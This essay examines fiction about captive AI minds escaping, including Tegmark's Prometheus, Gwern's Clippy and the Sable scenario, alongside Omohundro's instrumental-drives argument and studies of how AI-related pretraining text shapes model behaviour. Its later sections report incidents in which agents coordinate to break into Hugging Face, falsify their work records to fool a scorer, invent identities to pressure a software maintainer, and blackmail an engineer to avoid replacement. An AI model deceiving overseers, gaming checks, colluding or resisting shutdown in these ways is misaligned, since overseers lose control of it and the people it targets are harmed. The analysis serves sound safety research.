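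It is harder for a guard to tell what Socrates wants than what a single mind wants, because Socrates is a committee and one member's sincere promise doesn't bind the others. Face studies people more closely than its companions do, and a guard could easily mistake that attention for love. But Face wants people's admiration, which is different from wanting them to be well. Harms doesn't need an irresistible speech because he can show readers the calculation behind ordinary remarks.

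Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the Omegas, a group that builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it off the internet. In this version, they stay in control and use Prometheus to get rich and take over the world. Later in the book, he tells versions in which Prometheus gets out. To explain why it would want to, he asks readers to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over five except them, and that a group of small children has locked them up and asked for help running the world. An adult in that cell might love the children and still try to leave, because explaining everything through the bars would take too long.

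In one of these versions, Prometheus chooses a guard named Steve, whose wife has recently died. It shows him a talking likeness of her and tells him that her old laptop would help bring back more of her. Steve smuggles the laptop in and connects it, and Prometheus escapes through it. Nathan picked Caleb for Ava because Caleb was lonely, but Prometheus has to find a lonely man itself. Steve's decision is believable for the same reason as Evelyn's in *Transcendence*. He wants more time with his wife so badly that the machine doesn't need a brilliant argument to persuade him. The scene also makes such escapes look hard to prevent. The Omegas could send a bereaved guard home, but they would also need to know what every other guard had lost.

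Tegmark uses the tale to start a discussion, and the book doesn't depend on it. He also describes other ways Prometheus could escape, some without persuading anyone, so a reader who thinks she would have left the laptop at home has addressed only one of the escape routes.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen left out the guard in "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022). In the story, a technology company is running an automated search for better AI programs, and no one is paying much attention. One program has learned from text on the internet, including discussions of an imaginary AI, called Clippy after the cartoon assistant in Microsoft Office, that turns the world into paperclips. The program considers whether it might be Clippy and finds that acting the part leads to more reward. It escapes over the network and destroys humanity.

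Gwern supports the steps with links to real research papers, which makes the story read like a technical report gone wrong. The links are evidence that people have built or studied the separate parts, but not that the parts would work together, in that order, on the first attempt. Still, his change of setting is a serious point against the older stories. In 2002, Yudkowsky argued with people who planned to seal an AI in and talk to it through a single text channel. Twenty years later, companies were training programs on machines with network connections, and Clippy doesn't need to persuade anyone to release it because it isn't confined.

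### Sable and its critics

Yudkowsky returned to fiction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The middle of the book follows Sable, an AI that a company named Galvanic sets to work overnight on famous unsolved problems in mathematics, with far more computing power than earlier models had. While working, Sable concludes that it will get more of what it wants if it is free of Galvanic, and hides this from the people who train it. It gets a copy of itself out of the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, many of whom don't know what they are working for, and becomes harder and harder to remove. It later releases a disease that gives people cancer, so that the world depends on AI to design treatments, and in the end everyone dies.

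Sable uses nearly every method in these stories. It deceives its makers as HARLIE does, spreads as P-1 does, and hires people as Wintermute does. It causes the disease and then profits from the cure, much as STEM does with Grey's injury. Galvanic's staff are gatekeepers only briefly, and they never have the long conversation that the 2002 experiment was about.

Some reviewers who shared the authors' worries disliked the scenario. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thought it depended too much on a sudden technical leap and sounded like science fiction, a charge sceptics already make against the authors. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected more generally that the book's argument depends on AI improving abruptly, an assumption it doesn't defend well enough. If progress is gradual, people might catch a weaker Sable trying something similar and learn from it.

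*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says it is not predicting Sable's particular path. It compares the situation to playing the best chess program, where a person can be sure of losing without knowing any of the program's moves, and anyone who could predict those moves would play as well as the program. The book also argues that its case doesn't require a sudden leap in ability, since a slower climb past human ability would lead to the same outcome.

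The chess comparison answers the complaint that a real AI wouldn't do what Sable does, but not the doubt that the game would be so one-sided. A chess program is certain to win because both players start with equal pieces and one plays far better. An AI in a company's data centre starts with very few pieces, and the dispute is over how much cleverness can make up for that. The case has to rest on the reasons given in the rest of the book, because Sable wins only because the story was written that way, just as Yudkowsky wrote his aliens to lose.

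### What a story can prove

A story can be a good answer to someone who says that something is unimaginable. Before 2002, Yudkowsky kept meeting people who could not think of anything a machine might say to change their minds. Tegmark's story about Steve, a widower, gives them an example. Steve can be fictional and still serve this purpose, as long as everything he does is something a person might do.

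The details that make an escape story convincing also make that particular escape less likely. Suppose an escape needs ten things to go right, and each has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The whole plan then succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, although no single step seems doubtful to the reader. There may be hundreds of other routes, so the chance that a machine escapes somehow could be much higher. It could also be lower if the writer has overrated the steps, and readers can't tell which from the story.

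Yudkowsky had made this case himself in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), the year before his story about the aliens. He was tired of people bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when he mentioned advanced AI. He argues that stories don't use probability distributions. Characters can be ignorant, but an author has to decide what happens next and can't write "I don't know". To show what a story with probabilities would look like, he describes a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent, and who might be a different person.

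His larger complaint is that a film puts a very specific idea in people's heads before they have any reason to consider it. He measures the missing evidence in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Singling out an idea as detailed as the plot of *The Matrix* from all the other describable futures might take 100 bits. The first 98 would narrow the field to four candidates, so someone who begins by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped most of the needed evidence and is arguing about the last two bits.

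A film can also affect viewers who don't believe it. In the essay, Yudkowsky notices that people ask, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if the film were a case from history. They also generalise from films, so people who have watched the Borg, the cold, part-machine beings in *Star Trek*, expect anyone with a computer in their brain to be cold too.

Yudkowsky's own later fiction is open to the same objection. *That Alien Message* and the story of Sable both describe a specific future vividly, and readers may remember the disease in Sable's story long after they have forgotten the argument about the chess program. He does surround both stories with arguments and say what he wants readers to take from them, but those arguments still have to hold without the stories.

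Yudkowsky knew how hard it is to keep the two apart. The essay describes a discussion in which somebody argued that Vinge did not expect much from linking brains to computers, citing Tunç Blumenthal, a traveller from the far future in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Blumenthal is the most advanced person in the book but doesn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

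## How did the machines' motives change over the decades?

In 1957, the computer in *The Invisible Boy* wanted to rule the Earth. Later machines tried to get out because they wanted a child, political asylum, a view of a busy street or one man's love. In 2025, Sable wants to get away from its makers so that they can't interfere with its goals. It would have wanted this with almost any goals.

The table lists sixteen of them by date. Freedom here means whatever confinement denies the machine: a way out, a network connection, a body, or safety from being switched off. Freedom is an end if the machine wants it for its own sake, and a means if it serves some other aim. The last column is a judgement, and other readers and viewers would fill in some of it differently.

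| Work | What the machine wants | Freedom as end or means | Main methods used on people | Sympathy for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Invisible Boy* (1957) | To rule the Earth from orbit | Means | Hypnosis, implants, a child held to ransom | None |
| *Colossus* (1966) | To prevent war | Means | A polite request, then missiles | Little, though the film leaves room for doubt |
| *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) | To understand people and know everything | Means | A business plan, blackmail | Strong |
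| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | More memory and a safe place to run | Means at first, later an end | Money, interesting work, false data | Fairly strong |
| *Demon Seed* (film, 1977) | To live on in a human child | Means | Imprisonment, threats, appeals to grief | Mixed |
| *Neuromancer* (1984) | To join its other half | End, built in by its designer | Money, poison, an invented personality | Mixed |
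| *Star Trek*'s Moriarty (1988, 1993) | To live outside the holodeck | End | Hostages, a false ship | Mixed |
| *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) | To have offspring and to die | Means | False memories, later an honest offer | Fairly strong |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | To watch people at a busy intersection | Could be either | Pity and desire | Strong from Garland; viewers differ |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Peace | Means | Payment, a real grievance, mind control | Little |
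| *Westworld*, first season (2016) | To leave the park | End, though somebody scripted it | Persuasion and threats | Strong |
| *Upgrade* (2018) | To become human | Means | A staged injury, a cure, the chance of revenge | Little |
| "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) | Reward | Means | None needed to escape | None |
| *Subservience* (2024) | To make her owner happy | Means | Sex, imitation of his wife | Little |
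| *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) | To protect her family | Means | An open bargain | Strong |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | More of whatever it values | Means | Secrecy, hired helpers, a disease | None |

In eleven of the sixteen stories, the machine wants freedom only as a means to another end. Wintermute, Moriarty and Maeve want it for its own sake, and their stories appeared between 1984 and 2016.

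### Command, survival and birth

Until the early 1970s the machines mostly want to be in charge. Colossus has the best justification, since its makers asked it to prevent war and people start wars. "An invariable rule of humanity is that man is his own worst enemy," it says in the 1970 film. The Dissolve, which quotes the line, finds the film chilling because Colossus speaks without spite and might be right. Vincent Canby went further in his New York Times review, writing that the film's villain "may really be its hero". So audiences in 1970 could already side with the machine, even after it fired a missile at people.

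HARLIE and P-1 are more worried about staying alive than machines that want to command, so they have to consider who provides the money to keep them running rather than demand obedience. HARLIE sends the directors a business plan, and P-1 gives its programmer a grant.

Unlike P-1, which also appeared in 1977, the film version of Proteus IV wants a child. Over the next two decades, several machines want to be living beings or persons. Moriarty argues that he is alive because he thinks, and the Puppet Master asks a government to protect him. Wintermute is a less clear example, although its merger produces a new mind, as the Puppet Master's does eleven years later.

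It is harder for a machine to force people to recognize it as alive than to force them to obey it. Colossus can force Forbin to work for it, but a threat to destroy the *Enterprise* would not convince Picard that Moriarty is alive. Moriarty has to persuade him, and does so by asking about Data. The machines of this period therefore spend more time arguing about what they are, even if they also take hostages. But SID 6.7, who appeared in the same year as the Puppet Master, wants a body so that he can kill people on television.

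### A maker to resent

By the 2010s, many of the machines have one particular man to resent. Ava has Nathan, Ultron has Stark, and Tau has its maker, a kidnapper who punishes it. Earlier owners were more often institutions, such as the government behind Colossus and the company behind HARLIE. Nathan and Tau's maker keep their creations at home, and Stark experiments on his in his own laboratory, which makes a grudge easier to write than one against an institution.

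The wish for freedom is strongest in this decade too, in Maeve and perhaps in Ava. It is easy to sympathize with because a prisoner's wish to leave a cell needs no explanation, unlike a machine's wish to merge with another program or to have a child by its designer's wife.

Ultron is the decade's main example of a machine that misreads its instructions, but Colossus had done the same forty-nine years earlier. Ultron also quarrels with Stark, and a viewer can't tell whether the quarrel or the misreading did more damage, so the film is a poor warning about badly worded orders. STEM wants to become human, as Proteus did, and shows no sign of resenting the inventor it has enslaved, so it doesn't fit the decade's pattern.

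### Have attachment and indifference become commoner?

Attachment, in which a machine wants one person's love or safety above everything else, drives stories in both the 2010s and the 2020s. By 2013, the Machine in *Person of Interest* was altering its own code to look after Finch. Will Caster gave up his life at his wife's request in 2014, and Tau risked punishment for Julia in 2018. In the 2020s, Alice kills for Nick, M3GAN makes plans for Cady, and J2 in *Archive* walks into a lake when George no longer needs her. So few stories can't show that attachment has become more common. Alice tries to drown a baby, which Finch's Machine never did, so attachment may at most have become more dangerous.

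Indifferent optimisation means pursuing a goal as far as possible and harming people only because they are in the way or made of something useful. Clippy and Sable come close to this, and *Crystal Society* had already given one robot several single-minded goals in 2016. All three come from writers who take part in debates about the dangers of AI. The motive is still hard to find on screen. The Entity in *Mission: Impossible* is impersonal, but it sets out to start a nuclear war, so the deaths would hardly be a side effect.

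Screenwriters have a practical reason to avoid indifferent machines. The plot depends on a person who feels something for the machine, and it helps if the machine seems to feel something back. Gwern Branwen could leave out the gatekeeper, but a film would lose most of its scenes without one.

Alice combines attachment with optimisation. Being devoted to Nick has left her indifferent to everybody else, including his children.

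### Why different aims lead to the same escape

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a general reason why machines with such different aims might behave alike. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Nobody has told it to stay alive, but it can't play if someone switches it off. Suppose it expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on, and resisting has a one-in-ten chance of working. Resisting gets it 100 games on average and giving in gets it none, so it resists unless the attempt itself would lose it more than 100 games. It doesn't need to fear death to reach this decision, and it would decide the same way if its goal were curing leukaemia.

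The same reasoning leads to other instrumental goals. More energy, matter and computing time would help with almost any task, so the robot tries to acquire them. Improving its own programs would make it better at chess for the rest of its existence. It also guards its goal against changes, because it would stop playing chess if somebody reprogrammed it to play draughts. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

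In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which accompanied the paper, Omohundro added that the robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself, and compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He explained why he expected advanced systems to become so single-minded. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such waste, and economists can show that an agent free of it behaves as if it were maximising one consistent measure of value. Much of the argument depends on this step, and a program that can't plan far ahead or revise itself might never acquire these drives.

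The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might use up the Earth to build more computers. Mark Waser, by contrast, argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, making very capable systems less of a threat. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that people at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to shout at him, although his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the logic.

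Thomas J. Ryan worked out part of this in *The Adolescence of P-1*, thirty-one years before Omohundro's paper. P-1 wishes to survive, though nobody gave it that goal. Its two original goals, storage and secrecy, also match Omohundro's drives towards resources and self-protection, but Gregory wrote them into P-1, whereas the chess robot would develop such goals by itself while trying to play chess.

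Omohundro's robot needs nothing like P-1's hunger and fear. It would protect its original goal, while P-1 stops obeying one of its instructions and comes to value survival for its own sake. These differences make P-1 more likeable but a less exact illustration of the argument.

Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with the idea that a machine might give itself a desire to take revenge even at some cost to itself, and let its enemies know about it so that they would hesitate to harm it. Ultron's grudge, by contrast, deters nobody and makes the Avengers more determined to destroy him.

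Omohundro's argument explains why writers could change the machine's aim so often without changing the escape. The eleven machines that want freedom as a means are not evidence that he is right, because a writer who wants this plot has to give the machine a reason to get out, and will naturally choose an aim that its confinement frustrates.

### What larger studies of fiction have found

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works, some of them non-fiction. They identified four hopes, each of which turns into a matching fear if people lose control. People hope AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life free of work, but fear becoming useless. They want machines that satisfy their desires, but worry that people will stop needing one another. They hope for power over others, but fear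 that the machines providing it will rise up.

The stories about confined machines are spread across these pairs of hopes and fears. Stark wants protection and gets an uprising. Nick buys Alice to make life easier, then nearly loses his family after letting her satisfy his desires. In *Transcendence*, Evelyn tries to keep her husband alive and can't tell whether he is still her husband. Kanta Dihal has suggested that the hopes and fears come together because a machine would need humanlike qualities to fulfil these hopes, and those qualities would also let it choose not to. Nathan wants a mind with imagination and self-awareness, which also enable it to imagine life without him.

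But the four pairs describe what people want and dread, and reveal little about what the machines want. Colossus, Ultron and Ava could all count as uprisings, although Colossus is enforcing peace, Ultron is angry and Ava wants to leave. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots*, a survey of 1,078 people in Britain, turned the eight hopes and fears into short statements. The uprising statement was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, with no reason given why a computer would use that power against anyone. Of those asked, 44 per cent had come across the idea. *Scary Robots* also describes the original eight categories as an account of English-language Western stories.

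A Japanese team took a more statistical approach. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, asked six critics and a writer from Japan's science fiction association to help them choose 115 artificial minds from works published between 1912 and 2019. Two experts scored each mind on nine qualities, such as consciousness, language, network connection and human shape, and agreed closely with each other. The researchers then used cluster analysis, which groups items with similar scores, and found four types:

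- **Human:** 46 conscious, talkative minds in humanlike bodies, including Astro Boy.
- **Buddy:** 26 minds built into vehicles or equipment that work alongside people. HAL 9000 is one of them.
- **Infrastructure:** 25 networked minds that often run buildings or whole systems, such as Wintermute and Skynet.
- **Machine:** 18 automatic devices with little language or awareness.

The infrastructure minds all date from 1970 or later. They make up about 19 per cent of the sample for 1946–1995 and 38 per cent for 1996–2019, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of totals for these periods. The increase is consistent with the move from stories about sealed computers to stories about escapes through networks. These figures can't show whether the networked minds wanted different things, because motive was not one of the nine qualities.

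Friendliness is the closest quality to motive. The infrastructure group averages 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, surprisingly close to the humanlike group's 0.84. Since the infrastructure group includes Skynet, many of its other members must be very friendly. Fiction has plenty of helpful machines on networks, and a history that covers only prisoners and schemers leaves them out.

Of the 115 minds, 55 come from works first published in Japan, 52 from the United States and three from Britain. Novels account for 93 and films for seven. The researchers warn that their results may reflect Japanese culture, and they planned to add more films. A similar study of confined machines would need a list of stories chosen by clear rules and two people to record each machine's motive independently.

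### Ideas about machine minds, or the fears of the day?

A different choice of stories might give a different pattern. These sixteen were hand-picked, ten are films or television, and most are American or British. Only *Ghost in the Shell* comes from outside the English-speaking world. Osawa and colleagues discuss a Japanese novel that would have belonged here, Satoshi Hase's *Beatless*, in which AI systems that run society influence people through humanlike machines, partly by exploiting how people respond to gender. This method is close to Ava's, though the book may get so much attention because Hase is one of the study's authors.

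Some recent stories also reuse old motives. The Entity takes control of nuclear weapons in 2025, as Colossus did in 1966. AMELIA wants to merge with another AI, as Wintermute did. The digital crew in "USS Callister: Into Infinity" want freedom, as the machines in *Westworld* did, and a place where nobody can hunt them.

Another, simpler explanation for the changes is that writers borrow from the technology and worries around them and have no theory of machine minds. The Dissolve points out that computers in the 1960s and early 1970s filled whole rooms, and few people had ever used one, so audiences could believe almost anything about them. The atomic bomb had recently given people a new way to imagine the end of the world. When Jean-Luc Godard made *Alphaville* (1965), about a city under a computer's rule, he filmed it in the new glass and steel buildings of Paris. A Royal Society report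 also says that hopes and fears about intelligent machines have changed as the machines developed.

The technology of each period explains well who owned the fictional machines and what methods they used. Governments had the big computers in 1966, virtual reality was attracting attention when Moriarty and SID appeared, and by 2014 it was easy to imagine the founder of a search company choosing a victim by his search history. Technology is less useful for predicting whether a machine will be friendly. The critic Alexander Wiegel contrasts HAL with GERTY, the computer that helps the hero of Duncan Jones's *Moon* (2009), and argues that by then people had become more familiar with AI and less paranoid about technology. But in 2015, when audiences were even more familiar with AI, the machine in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* tried to exterminate humanity.

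The two machines of 1977 are the best test of whether the technology of the day explains a machine's motives, because their writers had the same kind of computers to draw on. In *Demon Seed*, Jaffe and Hirson wrote a machine that wants to be born, while Ryan wrote one that wants more memory. The technology can't explain that difference. Ryan thought about what his program's instructions would lead it to do, while Jaffe and Hirson were adapting a novel about a woman trapped in a house and needed a reason for the computer to keep her there.

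## Do these stories predict or influence what real AI systems do?

Writers choose a machine's motives to suit their plots, but they may still have predicted how real AI systems would behave, or the systems may have picked up the behaviour from stories. Prediction is easier to check, because it only requires real systems to do what the stories describe. Showing influence requires evidence that the systems would have behaved differently without the stories. If a system learned to deceive people from *Ex Machina*, its behaviour would show how widely the film had spread, but would be little evidence of Garland's foresight.

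### Two tests that went wrong

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and using websites. In the test, each agent was given a known software flaw and had to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI let METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

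The agents seem mainly to have been trying to understand the program that scored the test. Many of them had tasks that could not be completed in the intended way, because the flaw they were supposed to use did not lead to the hidden text. They soon worked out the text by a shortcut. But they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for clues about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had.

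Two weeks later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

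### How much of the plot came true?

The two incidents match the four elements of the fictional plot unevenly:

| Element | The attack on Hugging Face | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Confined machine mind | A crowd of agents, each supposed to work alone | Agents with open internet access, none of which tried to break out of the test system |
| Gatekeeper | Nobody the agents had to win over | The maintainer, who could approve the code |
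| What the machine wants | A passing score | To solve the task |
| Person it manipulates | Rarely anybody | The maintainer, without success |

AISI's case matches the fiction more closely. An agent took an unauthorised action and tried to deceive a person who could give it what it needed. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deceit as a by-product of pursuing the task. The maintainer behaved better than most fictional gatekeepers, though AISI adds that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the attempts from succeeding.

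Some smaller resemblances are surprisingly close. In *Person of Interest*, the Machine leaves its memory with typists. Similarly, one of the agents in OpenAI's test passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and more time left, and an agent in AISI's test left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

But neither report describes a single captive mind, or an agent that wanted a body, courted anybody or begged for its freedom. AISI says its agents' behavior was not an escape, because its staff had deliberately left the internet connection open. OpenAI's agents did get past their restrictions, but they were trying to cheat on a test, which none of the machines in these stories does. They also tampered with the records of their own work to try to fool the scoring program. In a summary with the same title as METR's report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators,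 says the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

OpenAI's agents resembled the fictional AIs even less in their attitude to being shut down. P-1 and Moriarty want to go on existing, but some of the agents agreed to end their own runs, or to risk failing, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Other agents recruited them for this and were sometimes pushy about it. One reluctant agent, pressed to keep a promise, wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining time, but then apparently decided to go ahead. This exchange between AIs is the closest thing to a persuasion scene in METR's report.

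The sacrifices fit the idea of instrumental goals better than they first appear to. Many of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their chance of passing, and a machine that values survival only as a means to a task has little reason to survive once it can't complete the task. That doesn't explain why they helped the others, but METR mentions that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be part of the reason.

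These accounts of motive are provisional. METR's investigators had six days and far more text than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to sort through it, and those agents made mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. AISI cannot yet say to what extent its agent thought it was in a made-up test.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls what AISI found "genie behavior". Genies in folklore are often prisoners too, but in the tales about wishes the danger comes from how the genie carries out an order. By that standard, Colossus and Ultron were better predictions of real AI behavior than Ava.

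An earlier test looks much more like the fiction. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers told the model Claude Opus 4 that an engineer was about to replace it and let it discover that he was having an affair. In most runs it threatened to expose him. The digital crew in "USS Callister" make the same kind of threat, and HARLIE also resorts to blackmail. Fortune (2025) reports that the scenario left the model only two real options, to accept being replaced or to attempt blackmail, and calls the test "fictional and highly contrived". The result is still evidence about Opus 4, but the test resembles a thriller mostly because of how the researchers wrote the scenario.

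Later tests have found failures that are less like film plots. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling material and coaching whistleblowers.

The stories were therefore right that a machine might exceed its instructions and lie to somebody who stood in its way. This was fairly easy to predict, since dishonest people do the same. Readers who remember the correct predictions and forget the romances and robot bodies are making the mistake Yudkowsky warned about. Most of the stories were wrong about why a machine would behave this way. Ryan came closest in 1977, because P-1's deceit follows from two dull instructions.

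### How could a model learn from a story?

A large language model is first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word in an enormous quantity of writing, and after each prediction the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer a little more likely. The writing includes science fiction, film reviews, plot summaries and arguments about whether AI will kill everyone, so the model gets better at predicting what an AI character will do next.

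At this stage the model has no settled character and will continue almost any text in almost any voice. Its makers then use example conversations and ratings of its answers to turn it into a helpful assistant, a step called post-training. But because the assistant is also an AI, the model may draw on what its training text says about AIs. If most of the AIs in that text lie to their makers when threatened with being switched off, the model may treat lying as normal behavior for an AI and do the same in that situation. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what the makers intended. Gwern Branwen had already used the idea in his story about a program that wonders whether it is Clippy.

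The hypothesis is hard to test on finished models, because nobody can remove what a model trained on internet text has learned from stories like *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A clean test would require training several models from scratch on different text, which is expensive.

### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran that experiment and call it the first controlled study of the question. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, parameters being the numbers that training adjusts. Each model read about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The four differed in what they read about AI:

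- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same text after the researchers had used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, including unflattering mentions of characters such as HAL 9000. The list caught about 9 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.
- **Misalignment added:** ordinary web text, with about 1 per cent of extra documents in which AIs misbehave.
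- **Alignment added:** ordinary web text, with about 1 per cent of extra documents in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

Other AI systems wrote most of the extra documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one that has some practical benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The idea came from *AI 2027*, a forecast written largely as a story.

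The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents did not cover. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Model | Situations the extra documents covered | Situations they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
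| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to new situations. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding millions of them raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points on the rehearsed questions and didn't raise it on the others. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a score of 51 per cent doesn't show a general preference for misbehaving. The better evidence of harm is that the filtered model did well, which suggests that ordinary talk about AI makes models somewhat worse. But the filter removed news, technical papers and forum arguments along with the fiction, so this result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from stories.

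Post-training narrowed most of these gaps but did not close them. All four models were trained on the same set of more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, and with an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the model with good examples 9 per cent. The model trained on extra accounts of misbehaviour now did better than the unfiltered one, the opposite of what the hypothesis implies. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. However, the harm lasted when they added the bad documents only towards the end of pretraining.

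Tice and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. A choice between two written answers shows which action a model favours, but not what it would do over days of work with real tools. Their models are far smaller than commercial ones and had simpler post-training. They also trained each version only once, using about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

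A smaller experiment gives another reason to doubt that training on documents has a permanent effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on a test of such compassion, against 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect that Tice and colleagues found may have lasted because they used millions of documents rather than thousands.

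### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

Anthropic has since connected its blackmail test with science fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues argue that Claude, the company's family of models, took the test for "the beginning of a dramatic story" and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

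They considered two other explanations, that Anthropic's post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or that it was a side effect of training for other skills. They came to prefer a third, that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. In the blackmail test, Claude had tools and no safety training that obviously applied, so it fell back on patterns from the text it had first been trained on.

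A related test, about sabotaging cancer research, supports this directly. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Post-training had taught it how Claude behaves, and under another name it seems to have drawn on a more general idea of how AIs behave.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on AI-written stories about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. The stories were not about blackmail, and many were about difficult conversations. They describe what the AI character is thinking, how it copes with criticism and why it acts as it does. Together with documents about the constitution, the stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The models in these experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail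 scenario, so they could not have recognised it.

The results show that stories can improve a model's conduct, but not that older stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. Anthropic got larger improvements without fiction by training a model to give users thoughtful advice about their own moral dilemmas, and smaller ones by adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure what makes a story effective, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

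Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, in a version for general readers, reports that Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96 per cent of test runs and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test. The post blames the blackmail mostly on the company's own training rather than on fiction. Haiku 4.5 was trained on very similar scenarios, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than those of later models. The test also doesn't cover every kind of manipulation, and less than three months after the post appeared, Mythos 5 was inventing people to put pressure on a software maintainer.

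### What would removing the stories achieve?

None of these experiments trained a model on *Demon Seed* or *Neuromancer* and measured the result. The documents that Tice and colleagues added are short, and each shows an AI in a situation from the test choosing one of the two actions and explaining why. The lesson of a novel or film is far less clear. Robby refuses to hurt a child, Will Caster gives up his life for a friend, and Proteus makes bad excuses throughout the book. A model might learn from these that AIs lie, that AIs can be decent, or that liars get caught. Films mostly reach a text model through reviews and summaries, which tend to leave out the ambiguity when they describe a murder.

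The behaviour may also have causes other than fiction. AISI attributes its agent's conduct to a hard task, a persistent model, open internet access and the lack of any instruction against deceiving people. METR points to tasks that nobody could complete. Neither explanation depends on science fiction. In the blackmail test, the models typically reasoned that being shut down would prevent them from achieving their goal. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and a system trained without any stories could reason the same way. But models have also been trained on Omohundro's argument, along with a large technical literature on how AI systems cheat and scheme. If training on accounts of misbehaviour encourages it, research papers may do as much damage as novels, and their descriptions of cheating on tests are closer to what OpenAI's agents did.

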